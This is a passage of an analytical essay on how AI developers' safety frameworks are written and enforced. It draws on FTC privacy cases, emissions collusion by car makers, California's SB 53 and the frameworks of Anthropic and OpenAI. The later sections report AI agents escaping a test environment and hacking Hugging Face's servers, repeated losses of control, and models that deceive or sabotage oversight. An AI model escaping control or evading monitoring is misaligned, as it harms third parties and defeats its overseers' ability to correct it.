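Tao and colleagues suggest other reasons for vague wording. AI systems behave unpredictably, so a company may not be able to say exactly what will happen to a piece of data. Products change every few months, so a precise statement can quickly become false. Companies that operate under many laws want one text that works everywhere, which may be why OpenAI replaced references to the CCPA with "local law." All three reasons apply to safety frameworks, and the first two would apply even if no one could sue.

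The strongest evidence against the dilution argument is that many companies overpromised. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) examined 249 policies and found that 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. These policies generally didn't meet the guideline's requirements. If fear of the FTC had governed what companies wrote, a false claim of compliance would have been one of the first things a lawyer deleted, since anyone can check it by comparing the policy with the guideline.

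Many companies also failed to do what their policies said, or left out things they did. Amos and colleagues compared the policies with earlier measurements of tracking on the web and found that companies greatly underreported their tracking. Wagner cites a study in which 40% of mobile apps behaved inconsistently with their privacy policies. Weak enforcement seems to have left many policies inaccurate, and it's hard to know from this what strong enforcement would have done. Regulators will have far fewer frameworks to check than the FTC had privacy policies, so an AI developer could be much more likely to get caught and could have a stronger incentive to hedge.

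### When enforcement creates a general standard

Solove and Hartzog make the best case that enforcing promises eventually raised the standard for everyone. The FTC began by holding companies to what they had written. Over time, they argue, its settlements came to work like a body of judge-made law. Lawyers closely read settlements in cases they had no part in to learn what the FTC expected, and advised their clients accordingly. The expectations became more specific, until some resembled rules.

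Suppose a company promises "reasonable" data security and hackers steal its customers' records. To show that the promise was false, the FTC has to say what reasonable security would have included, so its complaint might list unencrypted passwords and a known flaw that nobody fixed. Another company's lawyer reads the list and tells her client to fix the same problems. A vague promise can therefore backfire on the company that made it, because the FTC gets to decide what it requires.

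The FTC could also enforce the ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't depend on a promise, so a company can't defend itself by deleting the promise. The FTC had started by holding companies to something close to their own rules, and was building an outside standard on top of that.

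Critics doubt that settlements are a good way to make law. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), Rybnicek and Wright (then an FTC commissioner) argued that developing the law case by case had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines. They were writing about the ban on unfair methods of competition, but they also responded to Solove and Hartzog. A company may settle because it is cheaper than going to trial, and then no judge decides whether the FTC's demands were sensible.

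It is also unclear how much companies improved. Solove and Hartzog show that lawyers paid attention to the settlements, but they don't measure what the lawyers' clients did with people's data. *Understanding Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) found that the average policy in a sample of 261 complied with only 39% of the voluntary guidelines the FTC had issued in 2012. Those guidelines went beyond what the law required, so this finding doesn't refute Solove and Hartzog, but it does show that companies didn't adopt everything the agency recommended.

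A clearer example of changed practice comes from Italy, where the data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for suspected violations of the GDPR. Within about a month, OpenAI had explained its legal basis for using personal data and given users more control over whether it could train models on their conversations. The regulator was applying a law rather than OpenAI's own promises, so OpenAI could not have complied by promising less.

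The FTC's move from enforcing promises to applying general standards may be hard to repeat for AI safety. It depended on a steady supply of cases against many companies, most over fairly ordinary failures. Because so few companies publish frameworks, a regulator might see only one or two clear breaches a year, and the safeguards at issue could be obsolete before a pattern emerged.

The FTC's rule against retroactive changes could carry over more easily. Solove and Hartzog list such changes among the practices the agency has treated as unfair. A company that collected data under a strict privacy policy can't simply loosen the policy and apply the new version to that data, though it can apply it to data it collects later. A similar rule for AI would let a developer weaken its framework for future models but hold it to the old safeguards for models it had already released. Customers who chose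 a model because of those safeguards would keep them.

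## Car makers that agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust

A company can weaken its own promises by editing them, but weakening an industry's customary practices usually takes several companies holding back together. The US government accused American car makers of jointly holding back smog controls in the 1950s and 1960s, and in 2021 three German car groups admitted to a similar arrangement over diesel exhaust. Neither was a negligence case, but both show why competitors might want to hold each other back.

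### Detroit's joint schedule

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car fumes into smog. The car companies gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99% of American cars and trucks. In 1955 the companies agreed to share their patents on exhaust controls royalty-free.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying pollution-control patents from outsiders, according to the federal court in Los Angeles's summary in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969).

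One example was a device that feeds unburned gasoline fumes from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos*, and became standard nationwide on 1963 models. The government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. The companies denied wrongdoing.

A much more detailed account appeared in the Congressional Record (1971), where Representative Phillip Burton published what he described as a confidential Justice Department memorandum recommending criminal charges. It is a prosecutor's argument that no court tested, but it quotes many company documents and witnesses. An association official testified that the companies had an understanding to install devices on the same date and that none would go ahead until all were ready. He added that the joint dates sometimes hurried companies that weren't ready,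 so the arrangement could speed up installation as well as delay it.

The patent agreement also made it less profitable to invent a better device. If an inventor licensed a device to one company for 10 cents a car, any other member could license it at the same price. The inventor couldn't start a bidding war, and the first company to license the device got no lasting advantage from it.

Chrysler, which had developed a set of engine adjustments called the Cleaner Air Package, was the member most tempted to break the agreement. In 1961 its chief smog engineer told a Du Pont researcher that the rest of the industry would severely chastise Chrysler if it sought California's approval for cars that met the standard without an add-on device. In 1964 Chrysler sold Los Angeles County about 1,000 cars with the package, and Ford then offered the county cleaner cars for 1965, as a competitor would. But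 Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers," and a Ford employee reported that Chrysler's management was sorry and wanted to cooperate again. Chrysler didn't install the package on the cars it sold to the public until the 1966 models, when its competitors introduced their own systems.

California law forced that change by requiring exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved two devices. In March 1964 the association announced a target of fitting controls to 1967 models. Ford was privately preparing to fit them to 1966 models, but an internal memo recommended that the later date "remain our public posture." In June the state approved four devices from companies outside the car industry, and by August the car makers had announced that they could fit controls to their 1966 models.

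The suit never reached trial. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment. In October 1969 the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. They admitted nothing and paid no damages. Several states and cities objected because they wanted an admission, which would have helped them sue for triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. According to a summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept a ban on agreements to delay installing devices, expressly allowed lawful joint research, and was to expire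 after five years.

### Tank sizes in Germany

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Cars can remove them through selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can remove more of the pollution, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about average AdBlue consumption. If the figures were, hypothetically, a 15-liter tank and 15,000 kilometers between refills, a company that kept to both could use an average of at most one liter per 1,000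 kilometers, even if a larger dose would have cleaned the exhaust better.

European law already limited nitrogen oxide emissions, and the agreement concerned what the companies would do beyond that limit. The EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said they had the technology to do better than the law required, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The illegal "defeat devices" used to cheat emissions tests were a separate matter, and the Commission had no indication that the companies had coordinated on them.

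The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding on car emission* (2021). Daimler avoided its entire fine, about €727 million, by revealing the cartel, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). The Commission cut Volkswagen's fine by 45% because it cooperated. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) also lists reductions of 10% for settling and 20% because the case was novel.

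It is unclear how much dirtier the agreement made the cars. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* maintains that BMW's tanks were always well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognized this. Larger tanks would not have made the agreement legal, because such an agreement can break European competition law even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains.

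### How holding back together affects negligence

When jurors judge a firm by industry custom, its legal risk depends partly on what its competitors do. If one developer adds a safeguard that the others omit, a plaintiff can cite it against them even though they have changed nothing. Firms that jointly reduce safeguards can therefore save money on both the safeguards and lawsuits.

In the smog case, the companies' main worry was regulation. In July 1964 a Du Pont researcher doubted that Ford and General Motors could delay exhaust controls until 1967 if California approved Chrysler's package. But here too, one company's better practice made it harder for the others to say they needed more time.

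In this invented game, firms C and D each choose basic or strong safeguards for their AI models. Strong safeguards cost a firm $30 million a year and prevent $50 million a year in expected harm to strangers. A firm with basic safeguards has to pay for that harm if a jury finds it negligent. The chance of that finding is 20% if the other firm's safeguards are also basic and 80% if they are strong, so the expected liability is $10 million or $40 million a year. If only one firm has strong safeguards, it takes $25 million a year in business from the other.

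| Yearly result, in millions | D: basic | D: strong |
|---|---|---|
| **C: basic** | C loses $10, D loses $10 | C loses $65, D loses $5 |
| **C: strong** | C loses $5, D loses $65 | C loses $30, D loses $30 |

Whatever D does, C is better off with strong safeguards. It loses $5 million instead of $10 million if D's safeguards are basic, and $30 million instead of $65 million if they are strong. The same is true for D, so competition leads both firms to choose strong safeguards.

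Both firms would still prefer the top left corner, where each loses only $10 million. Agreeing to stay basic would save them $40 million a year together. Strangers would suffer another $100 million in harm and recover only $20 million of that in court.

The agreement would be fragile, because either firm could gain $5 million by secretly preparing strong safeguards and announcing them first. C and D would therefore want rules that made breaking the agreement less profitable. The car makers' alleged understanding that no company would publicize its own smog solution would have had this effect, because a cleaner car wins fewer customers if its maker can't advertise it.

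### When firms match each other without agreeing

Suppose customers won't pay to protect strangers, so the $25 million disappears. If D's safeguards are basic, C loses $10 million by keeping its own basic and $30 million by improving them. If D's are strong, C loses $40 million by keeping basic safeguards and $30 million by matching D. Each firm's best choice is now to copy the other. Two firms with strong safeguards will therefore keep them, but two with basic ones can go years without improving them, even if they never discuss it.

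This can happen even if the $25 million is available. If C expects D to match any improvement within a year, C gains $5 million in the first year and then loses an extra $20 million every year after that, so a patient firm may decide not to start.

A Ford engineer described this kind of reasoning in 1963, when he told an inventor's representative that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive." On its own, the remark describes a company watching its rivals. The evidence of an agreement came from other documents, such as the minutes of a 1958 meeting where the companies' engineering executives endorsed a uniform adoption date.

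Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which the government invoked in 1969, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can infer an agreement from circumstances, but a firm has not made one if it reads a competitor's announcement and independently decides to do no more, which lawyers call parallel conduct.

The Justice Department memorandum is a good example of how hard it can be to tell collusion from independent decisions. All the car makers rejected the four outside devices that California had approved and used their own systems. The prosecutors concluded that this wasn't good evidence of a boycott, because the companies' own systems compared well on cost and performance. They also checked a rumor that General Motors had increased its valve orders from a supplier, TRW, by 25% in return for TRW slowing work on its pollution device. Sales records showed that the orders had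 risen by about 19% in 1960, roughly as much as the industry's car sales.

It makes little difference to someone injured by an AI model whether developers agreed to a low standard or drifted into it. Antitrust law can break up an agreement, and immunity for the first company to confess gives each member a strong reason to come forward. Neither helps when the firms have only been watching each other, because there is no agreement to break up or confess. Hand's approach to negligence can help in both situations. In the version of the game without the $25 million, both firms will choose strong safeguards if juries find basic ones negligent more than 60% of the time, whatever the other firm does. That condition is hard to meet when no competitor has shown that the stronger safeguards work.

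### What would show an agreement among AI developers

No evidence has emerged that AI developers have agreed to weaken their safeguards. (A 2026 lawsuit alleges an agreement to slow AI development, which is a different accusation.) Similar frameworks would not prove such an agreement, because developers publish them and can easily copy each other. A developer could be acting independently even if its framework lets it relax its safeguards when rivals do. Several developers might also drop the same test in the same month because researchers had shown that it didn't work, or because a new law had made it redundant.

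Private contact before the change would be more revealing, especially if developers told each other which safeguards they planned to omit or promised not to announce an improvement first. Investigators should also look for a developer that had a safeguard ready, expected it to win customers, and shelved it after hearing from competitors. Chrysler's apparent retreat in 1964 fits this pattern. If internal documents show that the developer's engineers rejected the safeguard because it blocked too many harmless requests, the evidence of an agreement is much weaker. Complaints that a competitor had broken ranks would strengthen it, since they suggest that the companies thought they had a deal.

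Developers also have good reasons to cooperate on safety, and an antitrust case that targets the wrong conduct could discourage them. Chrysler warned in 1969 that the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. The European Commission's competition department tried to limit this problem by listing eight kinds of cooperation among the German companies that it saw no reason to investigate further. One was setting joint minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. Another was preparing a common position on future legislation, provided the companies didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

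AI developers could similarly agree on minimum tests before a release while leaving each company free to run more. This would raise the industry's customary level of testing if some developers currently do less than the minimum. But if the minimum is low, a developer that meets it could tell a jury that it did what the industry considers reasonable. The plaintiff should then be able to show who wrote the minimum and whether any of them already ran more tests.

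## California's SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires companies to publish and follow AI safety frameworks but lets them decide most of what they promise in them. California's 2003 law treated privacy policies in much the same way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law was the first state statute specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have followed with their own versions.

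SB 53 is close to a pure own-rules standard. A developer violates it by failing to follow its own framework, even if nobody is harmed. In the earlier example, Firm A would be breaking the law even though it is safer than Firm B, which would not be.

### Who has to publish what

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on a "large frontier developer." This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must write a framework, publish it on its website, carry it out and comply with it.

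The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines narrowly as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

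The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

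### Ten topics and no required level of safety

The law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics. For nearly all of them, the developer decides how much safety to provide.

| Topic the framework must address | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to adopt |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where to set them |
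| Safeguards | Which to use and how well they must work |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | What result would stop a release |
| Outside assessment | Who does it, how often and with what access |
| Updating the framework | What triggers an update, apart from a yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers the security must stop |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect and respond to them |
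| Internal governance | Who can overrule whom |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | How closely to monitor them |

Suppose Developer E promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test each model for help with biological weapons, and that it won't release a model that raises a novice's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Developer F writes in its framework that it assesses biological risk by suitable methods, consults outside experts where useful, and applies safeguards proportionate to its findings. Each then hires one laboratory, learns that its model raises a novice's chance of success by 15 points, and releases the model anyway. E has broken both of its promises, while F can argue that it kept all of its own.

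The attorney general might still have a case against F. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and requires F to describe how it defines its thresholds. F hasn't described any, so the state could argue that it never published a compliant framework. The maximum penalty for that is the same as for breaking one. The result would depend on how much detail a court requires. Even if the state won, F could comply by publishing a threshold of 60 points, which would be more specific but not much safer.

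An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a level of safety by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 is more modest. The California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency," though it added that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care." Judged as a disclosure law, SB 53 can work even when a company publishes a weak framework, if readers recognize the weakness and act on it.

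### How a developer can change its framework

A developer may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors don't do this" might be enough to justify dropping a commitment.

The 30 days also leave unclear which version of a framework binds a company before it publishes a change. Suppose a company decides on March 1 to drop a test, releases a model without it on March 10, and publishes the new framework on March 31. A court could hold that the published text still bound the company on March 10, or that the company was already following its amended framework and published the change on time. The legislature could settle this by making changes take effect only when they are published.

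The rule at least leaves a dated record of a developer's reasons for dropping a promise. But a developer can limit which promises the rule covers by writing a separate compliance document for the state and keeping its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company in this category. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company omits three promised safeguards and sells the model for 100 days, a court might count one violation, three or 300, so the maximum total penalty could range from $1 million to $300 million.

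The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how a developer manages them, and whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, the exemption would probably protect a company that announced that an outside laboratory had finished its tests because the laboratory had mistakenly told it so.

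The exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse the missing test. A company that sincerely misunderstands its own framework can still pay a penalty for failing to follow it, although a court might consider the violation less severe. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to avoid promises it might misread or fail to carry out.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Outsiders can read the framework and the transparency reports, but they usually can't see whether the company ran the tests it promised, so the state will often depend on employees to report violations. The law protects employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and lets them sue over retaliation. It also leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and offer the framework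 as evidence.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

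The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring extra safeguards whenever a model posed high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

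If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, a violation would also be harder to prove, because the attorney general would have to show that the company was wrong about its model's long-range autonomy, which nobody could measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

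Even if OpenAI lost on both points, the good-faith exemption might protect its statements that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, doubted that the wording was ambiguous and criticized OpenAI for not following its plan or updating it before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. A rule from contract law would fit, which is that a court may read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The case for this rule is stronger here than for most contracts, because the developer writes the framework alone and can correct it at any time. Courts are reluctant to penalize people under unclear rules, but that concern is weaker when the company chose the words itself. Without such a rule, a developer may get credit from readers for the stricter reading of an ambiguous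 promise, and can still rely on the looser one if the state investigates.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding its second condition to the framework before the release and publishing a justification. If its safety report narrowed the promise rather than explaining it, the change may have been a material modification that belonged in the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it "as needed."

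### The investigations after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that he was not the first official to do so.

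Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, and the case is now before the San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which Kasky used against Nike, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. SB 53 is not listed, but it could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law reaches "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other statutes.

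The older laws offer remedies beyond civil penalties, which are all that SB 53's enforcement section provides. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total could be large if the court counts many violations.

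SB 53's definitions may also fit the incident poorly. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A loss of control is one kind of critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore not have been required to report many of these losses of control.

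The framework duty fits better, since frameworks have to address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that models get around oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies." It uses these alleged breaches to argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so the state may not need SB 53 to use those policies against OpenAI.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It told Boone that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The state also accuses the company of withholding information, complaining that it answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, even an attorney general can have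 trouble finding out whether a developer followed its own rules.

When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. OpenAI can weaken its own framework and publish a justification, but it would presumably need the state's consent to weaken the agreement. A regulator that has something a developer wants, such as approval for a restructuring, can use it to get promises that are much harder to weaken.

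Private groups are also trying to get around SB 53's limits. Also in November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence that they know their models are dangerous. Since Proposition 64, such plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. If they can show this, companies will have another reason to be less frank about danger, although SB 53 was partly meant to encourage frank warnings.

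### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

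The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. "Unreasonable" is vague, and developers would have fought over its meaning, but they could not have loosened a standard set in law by rewriting their own frameworks. California also considered such a standard, and both states ended up enforcing mainly what developers write for themselves.

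Illinois's SB 315 adds auditors who check developers' compliance. This addresses a weakness of SB 53, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's documents with each other but could not inspect what the company had done. But as auditors get better at catching broken promises, developers gain more by making promises that are easy to keep. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use developers' commitments to shield them from liability.

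### What audits do to the text

Suppose a promised safeguard costs a developer $500,000 a year, and the penalty for omitting it is $1 million. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering the omission without audits, the expected penalty is $100,000. The developer saves money by leaving the promise in its framework and not delivering the safeguard.

Audits raise the chance of discovery to 80% and the expected penalty to $800,000. The developer will now either pay for the safeguard or delete the promise. It will pay if the promise brings in $700,000 worth of trust from customers and officials, and delete the promise if it brings in only $200,000. Readers lose only a false assurance when the developer deletes a promise it wasn't keeping. So audits give developers more reason to promise less, but they also get some promised safeguards built.

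The more worrying case is a developer that honestly tries to keep a difficult promise and succeeds 90% of the time. With the same chances of discovery, audits raise its expected penalty from $10,000 to $80,000. If the trust gained from the promise is worth less than $80,000, the developer will drop the promise and may later drop the safeguard too. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a much lower penalty for failures that the developer reports promptly than for those an auditor discovers.

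Auditors also have trouble with vague text. They can check whether Developer E hired two laboratories, but they can't easily check whether Developer F used "suitable" methods. If an audit reports only breaches of the framework, F could get a clean result and E a list of failures, even though both companies did the same thing. Financial auditors avoid much of this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards the company didn't write. AI auditors could at least list the commitments they found too vague to test, so that readers wouldn't take F's clean result as evidence that it did better than E.

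SB 53 already has some content rules that discourage undemanding frameworks. A developer must address all ten topics, including outside testing, even if it does very little of it. But some developers may just admit that they do very little, as most websites did in their "Do Not Track" disclosures.

The transparency reports are probably a better check, because they cover what the company did as well as what it promised. A developer that weakens its promise of outside testing still has to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing each new model. To improve that part of the report, it has to involve them more or lie and risk a penalty. Requiring more details, such as how long the evaluators had and what access they got, would make vague frameworks less useful to developers. The duty to address national, international and industry standards could also become more valuable if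 those standards become specific, although a developer can still explain why it isn't adopting one.

In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A developer has reason to prefer a stricter law to a stricter promise, because a law would also impose the cost and legal risk of an expensive safeguard on its competitors. But higher penalties or more audits would mostly pressure developers to keep whatever promises they had chosen to make. A required minimum set of tests and safeguards would also apply to developers that had promised very little.

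## How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer chooses which document that will be. Anthropic and OpenAI already had well-known safety policies. Each company wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its older policy voluntary. Anthropic then rewrote its voluntary policy and removed its best-known promise, to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

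### One document for the law and one for everything else

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

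OpenAI made the same split on May 28, 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. The document also covers the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The split limits what California can penalize. If a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it can argue that it has still followed its framework, as SB 53 requires. Negligence law and SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to the voluntary policy. The state could also argue that the policy meets SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI has made that argument a little easier, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* says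 that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases.

### Comparing the paired texts

OpenAI's two documents describe dangerous capabilities in much the same way. For example, a model that can automate entire cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets counts as "High" under the Preparedness Framework and "Tier 2" under the compliance document.

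The documents differ in what they require once a model reaches a given tier. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High needs specified kinds of safeguards before release. At the next level, "Critical," OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The compliance document has tiers but doesn't attach particular safeguards to them. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk," but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also implies that continued development depends on acceptable risk, but it never promises to halt.

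The compliance document is also slightly weaker on outside testing. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable evaluators are available. In the compliance document, it says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts." OpenAI could avoid hiring anyone under either text, but the Preparedness Framework does commit it to outside testing when those two conditions are met.

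OpenAI's compliance document is fairly precise about security. It lists encryption of model weights in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person for access, and detailed logs, all of which an auditor could check. OpenAI already has these protections, and the document leaves it more flexibility on decisions it hasn't made yet. A lawyer would recommend roughly this approach for a document that the state can enforce.

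Anthropic's enforceable compliance framework applies to more kinds of disaster than its current voluntary policy, including much smaller ones. The legal document therefore doesn't simply contain the company's weakest promises. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control, while the voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for radiological or nuclear weapons. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, whereas the compliance framework uses SB 53's definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. OpenAI's compliance document likewise covers "harmful manipulation," such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework stopped tracking in 2025.

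In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences. OpenAI's compliance document allows the company the full 30 days that SB 53 permits. Anthropic also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the voluntary policy's main procedures, which SB 53 does not require.

A critic could reasonably point out that OpenAI put its promise to halt development, probably the most important promise in either of its documents, in the document that California may not be able to enforce. A defender could reply that OpenAI would have a strong reason to delete the promise if the state could enforce it. In that case, readers are better off with an unenforceable promise than with none, as long as they know it is unenforceable.

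If the defender is right, voluntary policies should stay ambitious once companies separate them from the law. Anthropic is the better test because it split its documents first. Less than ten weeks later, it removed the pause provision from its voluntary policy, which counts against the defender's argument. Anthropic had other reasons to weaken the policy, even though the split had removed one by keeping it outside SB 53.

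### Earlier breaches and revisions

Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy for some time. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and reported several small breaches, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and "incorporate more flexibility into our policies," and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

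Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a good reason to change it. But the store manager faces the same problem with a rule that requires an inspection every three hours. A precise rule makes breaches clear, and the company can prevent them by relaxing the rule. Anthropic did this without pressure from a court or regulator. Under a law like SB 53, being three days late could have been a violation subject to a penalty, so companies would presumably feel more pressure to relax such deadlines.

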